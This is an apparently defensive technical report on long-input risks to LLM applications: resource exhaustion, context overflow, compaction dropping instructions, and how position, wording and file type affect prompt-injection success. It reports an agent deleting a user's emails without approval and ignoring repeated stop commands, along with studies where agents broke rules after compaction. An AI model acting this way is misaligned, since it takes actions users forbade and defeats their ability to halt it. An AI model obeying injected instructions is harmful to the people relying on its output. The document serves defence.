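An application can't enforce a token cap until it has tokenized at least part of the text. By then it has received the upload, decompressed it and extracted the text, and each step can exhaust memory or processor time. OWASP's 2025 entry lists a continuous stream of inputs larger than the context window as a vulnerability in its own right. Rejecting such an input still uses resources, though fewer if the application rejects it early.

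An application that tokenizes an entire request before checking it against a token cap could process all 32 million tokens of a 128 MB request before rejecting it. A 4 MB limit on the extracted text would reject such a request before tokenization, and is still five times the 760 KB that 190,000 tokens of English take up. The token count would still be the accurate check for text within the 4 MB limit.

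A limit on upload size doesn't limit how large a compressed file becomes when it is decompressed. The application has to count bytes during decompression and stop at the limit, without relying on the size the file declares. Some files are also slow to parse even when they are small. If extraction runs in a separate process with its own memory and time limits, a bad file stops that process but not the assistant.

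Serving software can have flaws in the work it does before the model runs. The vLLM engine has had at least two. CVE-2025-46560, in the preparation of multimodal input, affects versions from 0.8.0 until the fix in 0.8.5. CVE-2025-48956, in the handling of web requests, affects versions from 0.1.0 until the fix in 0.10.1.1. An operator has to upgrade to remove these flaws, because a token cap applied after the vulnerable code runs can't prevent an attack on it.

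### An overloaded scanner

The scanner also reads untrusted text, and it can run out of capacity before the main model does. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that text in a document or web page can keep a scanner built on a reasoning model busy long enough to delay the agent it protects and any other agents that share the scanner. If the law firm's 512-token scanner is a simple classifier that returns a score, it does about the same work on any 512 tokens. It could still fall behind if too many documents arrived at once.

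A time limit on the scanner keeps one document from blocking the rest, but the operator has to decide what happens to a document when time runs out. If the system fails open and passes the text to the model, anyone who can slow the scanner can get around it. If it fails closed and blocks the text, the same person can stop legitimate work. Failing closed is easier to accept in contract review, because the firm can hold the one contract for a person to look at. A live customer service system has less time, so its operator may feel more pressure to let messages through.

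### Controls for each gap

The settings below are illustrations for the law firm. Suitable values depend on how long its reviews normally take and how many it runs.

| Gap | Control | Possible setting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long outputs and hidden reasoning | Output cap | 8,000 tokens, including reasoning | The response ends before the review is complete |
| Many requests, growing conversations | Token budget per user and per contract | 5 million input tokens per contract | An attacker's document uses up the budget |
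| Slow requests that accumulate | Concurrency limit | Two reviews at a time per lawyer | An attacker uses several accounts |
| Agent loops and background processes | Limits on time and number of steps | 30 turns and one hour | A long but legitimate task stops early |
| Total bill | Spending cap | A fixed amount per day | The service stops for everyone |
| Decompression, extraction, tokenization | Early byte limits | 4 MB of extracted text | A small file is slow to parse |
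| Overloaded scanner | Time limit and concurrency limit | 30 seconds, then hold the contract | Legitimate contracts wait for a person |

A budget per user works best when the user is the attacker. In the law firm, if a contract from the other side caused long agent loops, it would exhaust the lawyer's budget and stop her other work. A separate budget for each contract confines the damage to that review. A budget of five million input tokens would cost at most $50 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price and would cover the thirty-turn session above.

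A user can also exceed a token budget if the application deducts tokens only when a response is finished. With 100,000 tokens left, the user can start twenty requests of that size at once, and all of them will pass the budget check. The application can prevent this by reserving the input tokens and the maximum output before each request starts, then returning any unused tokens when it ends. This is another reason to set an output cap, since without one the application has no maximum to reserve.

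Spending caps are the last resort because they apply to the whole account. They put a firm limit on the bill, which no combination of per-request limits can do. But an attacker who reaches the cap causes an outage instead of a larger bill, so the operator should set the smaller budgets to stop an abusive session well before that point.

### From Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption

OWASP's treatment of the problem has broadened in the same way. The first version of its list, published in August 2023, had an entry called Model Denial of Service (*LLM04*). The entry defines the attack as interacting with a model in a way that uses exceptionally many resources, which degrades the service for other users and may raise costs. It also warns about attackers who interfere with the context window.

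In the 2025 list, the category became Unbounded Consumption. OWASP (2024) said it had expanded the category to cover resource management and unexpected costs. The new entry covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. It also includes copying a model by collecting large numbers of its responses. The entry ranked tenth in a list ordered by criticality, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*.

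SC Media reports that OWASP's 2026 list, published in August, ranks this category sixth. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security firm's summary, calls this the biggest climb of any category and links it to reasoning models, multimodal models and agents that turn one request into many operations. It says that limits on request size and count are not enough, and that operators need cost controls that count tokens, hard spending caps and automatic cut-offs for loops.

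OWASP's ranking mostly measures what practitioners consider important. ReversingLabs reports that their vote makes up three quarters of the 2026 score and incident data the remaining quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection ranks first but would not make the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against prompt injection so heavily that fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

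Earlier editions relied on expert judgment without the incident data, so the new method may account for part of the move from tenth to sixth. The category also mixes deliberate attacks with runaway agents and model theft, so its rank does not measure how often long inputs take a service down.

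## What happens when the text exceeds the context window?

Suppose the other side sends the law firm a contract of 195,000 tokens, nearly 490 pages. With the 2,000-token system prompt and the 8,000 tokens reserved for output, the request needs 205,000 tokens, 5,000 more than the assistant's context window holds. When this happens, which is called context overflow, either the firm's application or the provider's server has to handle the excess.

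### Five ways to handle the excess

The software usually does one of five things:

| Behaviour | What the model loses in the example | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | Everything, because the model never runs | Unused |
| Drop the oldest text | The whole system prompt and the first 3,000 tokens of the contract | Lost |
| Cut the end | The last 5,000 tokens of the contract | Kept |
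| Cut the middle | 5,000 tokens from inside the contract | Kept |
| Compact | Whatever the summary leaves out | Kept if the software leaves it out of the summary and sends it again |

An error at least alerts the firm to the problem. If the contract is silently cut instead, the model still produces a review, which can look complete even though the model never received about twelve pages.

Cutting the end or the middle of the input preserves the system prompt only because the prompt comes first. If an application puts the lawyer's question after the contract, cutting from the end removes the question before any of the contract. Dropping the oldest text also preserves the system prompt if the software sets the prompt aside before cutting. In the example, the software would then remove only the first 5,000 tokens of the contract.

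Without that protection, whoever wrote the document controls how much of the system prompt the model receives. A 190,000-token contract fits, but each further token removes one token of the system prompt, until none is left at 192,000. At 191,000, the model receives only the second half of the operator's instructions, possibly starting partway through a rule. The extra text doesn't need to contain any instructions, so the scanner may not flag it.

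### AWS's first-in, first-out account

The best-known description of this failure, AWS's blog post on context window overflow, treats the context window as a first-in, first-out ring buffer. Once the buffer is full, each new token, whether input or output, pushes out the oldest one. If the law firm's assistant worked this way and reserved no space for output, the system prompt and the 195,000-token contract would fit with 3,000 tokens to spare. The model would write the first 3,000 tokens of its review normally. The next 2,000 would push out the system prompt one token at a time, and the model would write the rest without it.

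The post illustrates this with a 20-token window and a bot whose system prompt fills half of it. A user sends an overlong message that contains a competing instruction. By the time the bot has answered, the system prompt is gone and the bot has followed the user's instruction. The start of that instruction is gone too, because this kind of overflow removes early text regardless of who wrote it.

This accurately describes one overflow policy, but not language models in general. A model processes the sequence it receives, and the software around it determines what is left out.

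AWS also reports two demonstrations. In one, a long error log comes before a false statement that Amazon's storage service S3 is a computing service, and the model repeats the false statement. In the other, 10,000 repetitions of a five-character string separate an ordinary question from a request for other users' names. The model returns a table of five names, which AWS presents as retrieval of sensitive information.

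Neither demonstration shows that overflow caused the response. AWS doesn't identify the model or its window size, and it doesn't show what happens without the padding. A model can repeat a false statement it has just read whether or not anything overflows. The error log is only a few thousand characters long, so it would overflow only a very small window. The repeated string is 50,000 bytes, which is at most 50,000 tokens with a byte-pair tokenizer, or a quarter of the law firm's window. The table includes the standard placeholder names John Doe and Jane Smith, so the model may have invented it.

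### What the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces do

OpenAI's Responses API, which applications use to call its models, has two settings for input that exceeds the context window, according to *Module*, a reference page for OpenAI's Ruby library. Under "disabled", the default, the request fails with an error. Under "auto", the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. The description does not specify whether the operator's instructions are exempt.

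The documented meaning of "auto" has also changed. In an older reference page, OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, "auto" drops items from the middle of the conversation. Whether OpenAI changed the behaviour or corrected the description, a developer who relied on the older page would be wrong about which text is kept.

An item can be a whole message or tool result. If the law firm sends its contract as one message and the API drops only whole items, a 5,000-token overflow could remove all 195,000 tokens of the contract. The API may also start cutting earlier than expected. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that "auto" reduced anything over about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000 on several models with much larger windows. Even a single report like this is a good reason to test the setting before relying on it.

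When a conversation exceeds the context window, OpenAI's Realtime API, which serves live conversations, drops the oldest messages, or returns an error if the developer has disabled truncation. *Class RealtimeTruncation*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, gives the example of a model with a 32k window and up to 4,096 output tokens, which can hold 28,224 tokens before truncation begins. One of the settings refers to "post-instruction" tokens, and a user in another forum thread, *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*, infers from this that the system message is kept. That is plausible, but a statement from OpenAI would be better evidence.

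Anthropic's API handles overlong text differently depending on the model. *Understanding the context window*, an older version of Anthropic's documentation, stated that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward the API would return a validation error instead of silently truncating the text. On Claude 4.5 and newer models, the API accepts a request even if the input and the maximum output together exceed the window. If the response reaches the limit, generation stops and the API reports the reason.

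For the 195,000-token contract on a model with a 200,000-token window, this means the model reads the whole system prompt and contract but has only 3,000 tokens for the review instead of 8,000. The overflow cuts off the end of the review, not the input. If the application ignores the stop reason, the lawyer may mistake an unfinished review for a complete one.

| Interface | Behaviour on overflow | System prompt |
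|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API, default | Error | Unused |
| OpenAI Responses API, "auto" | Drops the oldest items | Protection unspecified |
| OpenAI Realtime API | Drops the oldest messages, unless the developer disables this | Probably kept |
| Claude API, 3.7 Sonnet up to the 4.5 models | Error | Unused |
| Claude API, 4.5 and newer | Stops the output at the limit | Kept |

AWS's description therefore partly matches two of OpenAI's settings, but it does not match the Responses API's default or the Claude API's behaviour. It may match some chat products, since Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can use a rolling first-in, first-out window.

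An application can also lose its instructions without any overflow. When a developer continues a conversation in the Responses API by passing the previous response's ID, the earlier instructions don't carry over, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, so the application has to send them again each time.

How a system handles oversized input depends on the interface and version, so these results can't be assumed to apply to Google's API or to local runtimes such as Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio. Operators using those need to know the configured window size, whether an oversized request fails and, if it doesn't, which text is dropped first. AWS suggests testing with inputs of varying lengths, some expected to fit and some not. Adding a harmless instruction to the system prompt, such as to begin every answer with a fixed phrase, makes it easier to notice when that instruction has been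 dropped. Operators should test each length several times, because a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in the context window.

### Why a larger window can still overflow

If the law firm switched to a model with a million-token window, the 195,000-token contract would fit, but the firm's own software might still enforce the old limit. The GitLab bug report *Code Suggestions API returns 500 error for payloads ≥100k characters* describes such a case. The model accepted 200,000 tokens, or about 800,000 characters, but inputs of 100,000 characters or more failed because of an outdated limit in GitLab's code. These failures were visible, but if the code had trimmed the text instead, developers could have gone months without noticing.

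A conversation that continues long enough will also fill any context window. The thirty-turn session described earlier, which grows by 3,000 tokens a turn, would exceed the space available for input at turn 32. With a million-token window and the same number of tokens reserved for output, it would exceed the limit at turn 298. An agent running unattended can reach that many turns.

The application often adds most of the text. In *Responses API*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes frequent overflow errors even though the system prompt had only 7,000 characters and the users' messages were very short. The developer suspected that the errors came from text the API had added, either file search results or the accumulated history.

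### How compaction loses an instruction

Compaction lets such a session continue by replacing its history with a summary. The model usually writes the summary, and agent programs typically request it when the window is 90 to 95 percent full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also offer compaction on their servers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a beta feature in which Claude writes the summary, and OpenAI's version can compact a conversation automatically when it crosses a threshold.

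Compaction works better on a long conversation than on a single long document. If the law firm's software compacted the contract on arrival, the model would review a summary of it and could miss the clause that mattered.

The security problem is that a summary can preserve the task but drop a condition on how to carry it out. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described what she believed was such a case. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's device and connects to messaging apps. In the posts Willison quotes, she had told it to check her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and not act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction as a result. It began deleting emails. Her screenshot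 shows her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

Accounts of the damage differ. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails, while the title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. The diagnosis is Yue's own, and she was not certain of all of it. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed something. Compaction could explain why the agent started without approval, but it is a poor explanation for why the agent continued after three new messages telling it to stop.

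The incident prompted a controlled test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *Lost in Context Compaction*, they gave an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and nearly the same instruction to wait. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue that did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction but did so afterwards in 30.

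The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 ended in unauthorised deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it. In one example the summary also changed the task, from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

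### How often summaries drop instructions

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different constraints into chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks of about 100,000 tokens. The compactors they tested kept 17 percent of the constraints on average. They kept more in shorter histories, about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens in the tool-using sessions. Part of the loss may come from how the researchers built the histories. Each chat joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summarising model had some reason to treat an early instruction as no longer applicable. But the research histories were single continuous tasks, and the open-weight compactors did badly on those too.

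Salle and colleagues found much less loss in real coding sessions. They extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction in 44 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The next summary kept 81 percent. Many of the constraints described features to build, and the summaries lost only 6 percent of these, but they lost 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what not to do or touch.

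Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary builds on the last one and nothing restores a missing rule. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating on a benchmark that asks an agent to rebuild a program. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

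The agents' scores on the same benchmark were similar however early the software compacted the conversation. The agents could recover their progress from their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. An operator who looks only at the finished work would probably not notice that the rules were gone. The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, since the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

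In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether compaction leads models to break rules, using simulated tasks where a rule forbade the final request. Seven models never broke the rule while it was in the context, but broke it in 30 percent of runs after one compaction. They broke it in 38 percent of cases where the summary dropped the rule and in none where the summary kept it. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary deployments. Raising the limit on summary length from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28 to 7 percent.

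Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. The law firm's system prompt is therefore fairly safe if the firm's software resends it unchanged. A partner's instruction in the third turn not to send a draft to the other side without her approval is at greater risk, both because it came from a user and because no model would follow such a rule unless told. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company rules like this one, but by only 6 for norms that models tend to respect anyway, such as not disclosing personal data.

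*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the loss to rewriting the text rather than shortening it. It cites an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it. Chen's results also count against the explanation, because keeping only the most recent text, which rewrites nothing, led to violations in 38 percent of runs, more than summarising did. A method that kept the oldest turn led to none. Violations seem to depend more on whether the software protects the text containing the rule than on whether it rewrites the rest.

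Rewriting carries its own risk because it can keep a statement but drop its condition. Suppose the partner says the client could accept a 60-day notice period if the board agrees. A summary might record that the client accepts 60 days, and the assistant would then treat an open question as settled. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes the same failure in agents' long-term memory, where it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

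### Keeping instructions in force

The first defence is to reserve space for trusted instructions before admitting anything else. The law firm's application should admit a document only if it fits in the space left after the system prompt, the output reserve and the existing conversation. This check would detect that the 195,000-token contract was too long before any provider's overflow policy applied, though the firm would still have to decide how to handle it. The firm should also leave OpenAI's truncation setting on "disabled" and have the application check the stop reason of every response. AWS recommends an alert when the window is nearly full, which gives the operator time to act before a long session overflows.

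For sessions that do need compaction, the software should keep the rules outside the summary and put them back word for word afterwards. Chen calls this pinning. In his main experiment, it reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens per compaction. Wang and colleagues automated how the rules are collected. A small model reads each user message and adds any constraint it finds to a list, which the software appends to the summary. This kept 90 to 95 percent of the constraints, and the main model complied with them in 93 to 96 percent of test questions. OpenAI's separate compaction service already preserves some of this text, because it returns all the user's messages followed by a single compacted item. That protects a user's instructions, but it would free little space at the law firm if the contract arrived in a user message.

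If a lawyer pastes a contract into a user message, the small model that collects constraints would also treat the other side's text as the lawyer's, and might add an injected instruction to the protected list. The application has to track who wrote each passage and collect rules only from the operator and the user. Untrusted text can also make a summarising model more likely to omit a rule, as Chen found.

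Even a pinned rule is just text that the model may not follow. In a further test by Chen, a message that impersonated the operator and cancelled the pinned rules led to violations in 17 percent of runs. Labelling the rules as the operator's own reduced this to 10 percent. Rules can also fail without an attacker, as in the 13 sessions where Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails despite a fresh reminder.

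Critical permissions therefore belong in code. The function that deletes an email or sends a contract can be written to run only after the user has approved that particular action on a screen the model can't operate. This requirement doesn't depend on the context, so neither overflow nor a bad summary can remove it. Yue's unanswered messages suggest that the stop control should also work outside the context, by ending the process or revoking its access to the account. Code can't enforce every instruction, however. It can block an email until a partner approves it, but an instruction to read the liability clauses with the client's interests in mind works only if it is in the context when the model reads the contract.

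## Does an instruction's position in a long input change whether the model follows it?

When a document fits the context window, the model receives all of it, including any instruction an attacker has hidden in it. Several experiments have found that models follow the same instruction more often in some positions than in others. If one position were reliably safe, developers could protect an application by putting untrusted text there.

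### Who decides where the text goes

An instruction's position can mean its place in a document, that document's place in the context, or the step of a task at which an agent reads the instruction. A different party controls each.

Whoever writes a document chooses where to put an instruction in it. In a contract, the other side's lawyers can put it in the first clause or the last schedule. Someone who can only post a product review has less choice, because the website's layout determines where reviews appear.

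The application decides where the document goes in the context. The law firm's assistant puts the contract after the system prompt, and could put the lawyer's question before or after the contract. Many applications use a retrieval system, which gives the model only the passages that seem relevant to the question. The system splits the documents into passages in advance and turns each passage into a numerical vector. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and puts the passages with the closest vectors into the context, often with the best match first.

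Splitting a document into passages and ranking them can undo the author's choice of position. If the system split the 100,000-token contract into 200 passages of 500 tokens and selected ten, the model would read 5 percent of the contract. A passage from the last page could come first, and an instruction in an unselected passage would never reach the model. The author can still influence which passages are selected, because a passage's score depends on its wording.

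The step at which an agent reads the text depends mostly on the agent and its task. The agent chooses which file to open or which tool to call next, within any order the user or the software imposes. An attacker who controls one web page usually can't decide when, or whether, the agent opens it.

### Moving an instruction within a document

The largest effect of position in a long document comes from a code-review test in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put injected text at the front, middle or end of documents in four tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, summarising an email thread and reviewing a code change. The text was written as a request from someone in authority for a particular result, such as approval of the code. They generated 100 documents for each task and ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The benchmark's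 documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, shorter than the law firm's contract.

In code review, the attack's success rate rose from 53 percent at the first line to 87 percent at the last. The model also approved 13 percent of code changes that contained no injected text, so the attack doesn't account for all of either figure. In email summaries, the rate rose from 62 to 70 percent, which could be due to chance with 100 documents. In résumé screening, the attack always worked, so the test couldn't detect an effect of position. The positions also differed in ways other than distance from the start. For example, the "middle" of an email thread was inside an attachment, and the "end" of a résumé was a footnote.

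In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested agents on 30 ordinary tasks in coding, tool use and office work. They put the same injected text at the start, middle or end of a file, page or message, and counted only runs in which the agent had read it. The end was the most effective position in all three areas. Its lead over the start was 11.7 percentage points for GPT-4o on tool use, but only 3.4 points for GPT-5.4 on office work and 0.4 on coding. The researchers note that this fits a recency effect, since text at the end is closer to the agent's next action. *ToolHazard* (2026) also found that injected text succeeded more often in the later fields of a tool's response.

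Two studies of memory poisoning found different patterns. In this attack, injected text tries to make an agent save a rule that will affect later sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, both running on DeepSeek and Qwen models. OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.3 percent of trials when the text was at the top of a document and 59.6 percent when it was at the bottom. However, the reported spread around each average was about 40 points, so the difference may be noise. Claude Code's results hardly changed with position. Each document was only a multiple-choice question, so the top and bottom were very close together.

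*Hidden in Memory* (2026) compared five positions for an injected instruction in a document and found that Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, was most vulnerable when the instruction was inside the document rather than at either end. On one of two measures, injection succeeded in 6 percent of cases at the very beginning, 53 to 61 percent at the three positions inside, and 3 percent at the very end. The second measure had lower rates but the same pattern. All these runs used a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. An instruction at the edge of the marked text may have been easier to recognise than one surrounded by ordinary content, but the experiment didn't test this.

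The table gives success rates in percent. The *Hidden in Memory* rows use the measure with the larger position effect.

| Experiment | Model or agent | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Résumé screening, same study | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email summary, same study | Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Code review, same study | Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 85 | 87 |
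| Tool use, Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.5 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Coding, same study | GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Office work, same study | GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Saving a rule, Huang and colleagues | OpenClaw | 73.3 | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| Saving a rule, same study | Claude Code | 87.8 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Memory poisoning, *Hidden in Memory* | Kimi-K2.6 | 6 | 58 | 3 |
| Memory poisoning, same study | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

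### Whether a long document hides an instruction

The 2023 paper "Lost in the Middle" suggests that a model might overlook an instruction deep inside a long document. Researchers gave models a set of documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models generally did best when it was near the beginning or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle.

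That finding describes how well 2023 models found facts. The 2026 injection tests show no comparable weakness in the middle. The middle was the least effective position in only two rows of the table, by less than 5 points each time, and for Kimi-K2.6 it was far more effective than either edge. These tests measured whether a model obeyed an instruction, so they don't show whether current models still miss facts in the middle. An instruction may also be easier to notice than a fact because it can stand out from the surrounding text.

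Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary text around the injection. They gave the model a paper's abstract, the abstract with two more sections, or the full paper. With no defence, the attack succeeded 92 percent of the time with the abstract alone and 98 percent with the full paper, so the extra text did not make the model less likely to follow the injected instruction.

The extra text did weaken defences that had worked on short inputs. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of the same Llama model trained to resist injected instructions. The attack never succeeded against it with the abstract alone, but it succeeded in 2 percent of cases with two more sections and in 78 percent with the full paper. Against PromptLocate, which finds and removes injected text, the attack's success rate rose from 13 to 45 percent.

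The full-paper figures need some caution because they match the averages over all four tasks, while the results given elsewhere for paper review alone are 100 percent for MetaSecAlign and 56 percent for PromptLocate. The increase is large with either set of numbers. Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they suggest that a longer input may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or that the injected and trusted instructions may gain or lose influence as their positions change. For the law firm, this means that a defence tested on a one-page text may not work on a 250-page contract.

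### The step at which an agent reads the text

*ToolHazard* found that attacks succeeded more often when the agent encountered the injected text earlier in its task. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested an agent running on GPT-4o-mini in 20 scenarios and varied which tool call returned the injected text. The attack success rate fell from 60 percent at the first call to 20 percent at the second, 10 percent at the third, and 0 percent at the fourth and fifth.

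Most of that decline occurred because the agent finished before it reached the text. Every scenario had a sequence of three tools, and the agent could often answer after using one. Rashidi recorded whether the agent got far enough to read the text, which makes it possible to calculate a second rate from only those runs:

| Tool call containing the text | Runs that reached it, of 20 | Runs that followed it | Success in all runs | Success in runs that reached it |
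|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Between the first and second calls, the rate fell by 40 points across all runs but by only 10 in runs that reached the text. The later rows may still reflect some real resistance, but they are based on seven runs or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injected text. At the first position, it called no tool in 9 of 20 runs and resisted the instruction in the other 11.

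Guo and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent read the injected text, to separate the effect of reading order from whether the agent saw the text at all. They used one office task with information in Slack, GitHub, Confluence and Jira, and had GPT-5.4 read the four sources in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. The injection succeeded 6.8 percent of the time when the agent read the injected source first, and 3.5, 5.4 and 4.9 percent of the time when it read that source second, third and fourth. The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment found no clear effect of order. It can't rule out a small effect, because it covered only one task and one model and the injection rarely succeeded in any position.

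The source made somewhat more difference, from 6.9 percent in Slack to 1.4 percent in Jira, though even those two intervals overlap slightly. Shorter coding tasks were easier to attack in the same study, with success averaging 23.8 percent when the agent had one job and 10.7 percent when it had four or five.

### The source that contains the text

In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, the type of file mattered much more than the instruction's position within it. GPT-5.4 followed the injected text 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file. When the text asked for database code with a known security flaw, GPT-5.4 complied in 79 percent of cases if the text was in the README, 28 percent if it was in a data file and 11 percent if it was in a code file. A README normally contains instructions for working on a project, so an injected instruction looks less out of place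 there. But the pattern didn't hold for every attack goal, and the agent never followed an instruction to delete a protected file.

The same deletion instruction succeeded in 66 percent of cases when the researchers put it at the end of the user's own request, where the model had no sign that anyone else had written it. An application that pastes a document straight after the user's question may also make it harder for the model to tell the two apart. Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. OpenClaw saved the injected rule in 99.4 percent of trials with plain text, 67.2 percent with PDFs and 54.5 percent with images. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text enters the task directly, while PDFs and images usually arrive through a tool and are more likely to count as untrusted. The law firm's application sends the contract as extracted text, so it should keep the contract separate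 from the lawyer's question and label its source.

An agent's task also leads it to some parts of a page more than others. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to use a copy of LinkedIn to find out whether a candidate could work in the EU. They planted a malicious link or button in one of four places and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked it. Across three open-weight models, attacks succeeded 4 percent of the time when the link or button was in an unrelated post, 9 percent in the candidate's own post, 29 percent in a recommendation and 52 percent in the candidate's About section. When the user told the agent to check the About section, the success rate there rose to 59 percent and fell in the other three places.

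### The effects of wording, model and goal

Changing an instruction's wording can have a larger effect than moving it. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Claude Code, an injected rule succeeded in 83 percent of trials when it sounded like a request from the user and 48 percent when it was impersonal. Moving the text changed the result by at most 5 percentage points. In Rashidi's tests, success at the first tool call ranged from 25 percent for a plainly worded request to 75 percent for text that gave the agent a new role. Rashidi ran each wording only 20 times, and none of the comparisons was statistically significant.

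Models also differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, the same injected text succeeded in 67 percent of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2 percent against GPT-5.4, 0.6 percent against GPT-5.6 and none against Claude Opus 5. A position effect measured on a vulnerable model therefore can't predict the effect on a resistant one, where the attack's success rate may already be close to zero.

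Even for one model, the rate depends on what the attacker wants. GPT-5.6 almost never followed Guo and colleagues' text, but Liu and colleagues' text succeeded against it in 61 percent of cases on average, compared with 8 percent when there was no attack. Guo and colleagues' text asked for separate actions, such as copying a password file, while most of Liu and colleagues' attacks asked for a favourable answer to the question the model was already considering. The tests also used different wording, so the goal may not explain the whole gap. An attack that seeks a favourable answer is closer to the law firm's risk, because the other side would gain most from a review that approved a bad clause.

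### What a defender can infer

Position affects how often the attack succeeds in some systems, but these experiments haven't identified a safe position. If a developer relied on the code-review result and put untrusted text only at the front, the attack would still succeed in more than half of cases. OpenClaw's average attack success rate was highest at the front, so the same rule might make that system more vulnerable. The law firm also has little control over where text appears in the contract, because the other side writes it.

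Developers can instead repeat the operator's instruction after the document. In Liu and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of cases with this repetition and 94 to 100 percent without it. Huang and colleagues had better results with a reminder that specifically forbade saving rules from outside sources, placed before and after the user's request. On Claude Code, it reduced the injection success rate from 83.3 to 6.7 percent with PDFs, but only from 96.7 to 84.4 percent with plain text. Once the agent had saved a rule, the reminder did almost nothing to stop it from acting on the rule in later sessions.

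Rashidi proposes removing injected instructions from only the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there. This defense would have missed the other six. The proportion is also partly due to the tasks being short, since they often ended after one tool call. An agent that had to open ten exhibits before reviewing a contract would read most of its untrusted text after the first call.

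Developers can test how position affects their own system by placing a harmless instruction at several points in documents of realistic length. They should record both whether the model received the instruction and whether it complied, since a low success rate may only mean that the agent stopped early or the retrieval system selected other passages. With 100 runs at each position, the margin of error for each rate can be nearly 10 points. The model's own warnings are a poor substitute for this record. In Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests, GPT-5.4 openly rejected only a third of the injections that it read but didn't carry out, and ignored the rest.

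Inspection therefore has to cover the whole document, including any text beyond the scanner's limit. Approval checks in code are still necessary for attacks that inspection misses, and they work wherever an instruction appears in the contract. They can't prevent a biased review, because the assistant is supposed to write reviews. To catch one, a lawyer has to compare what the review says about the important clauses with the contract itself.

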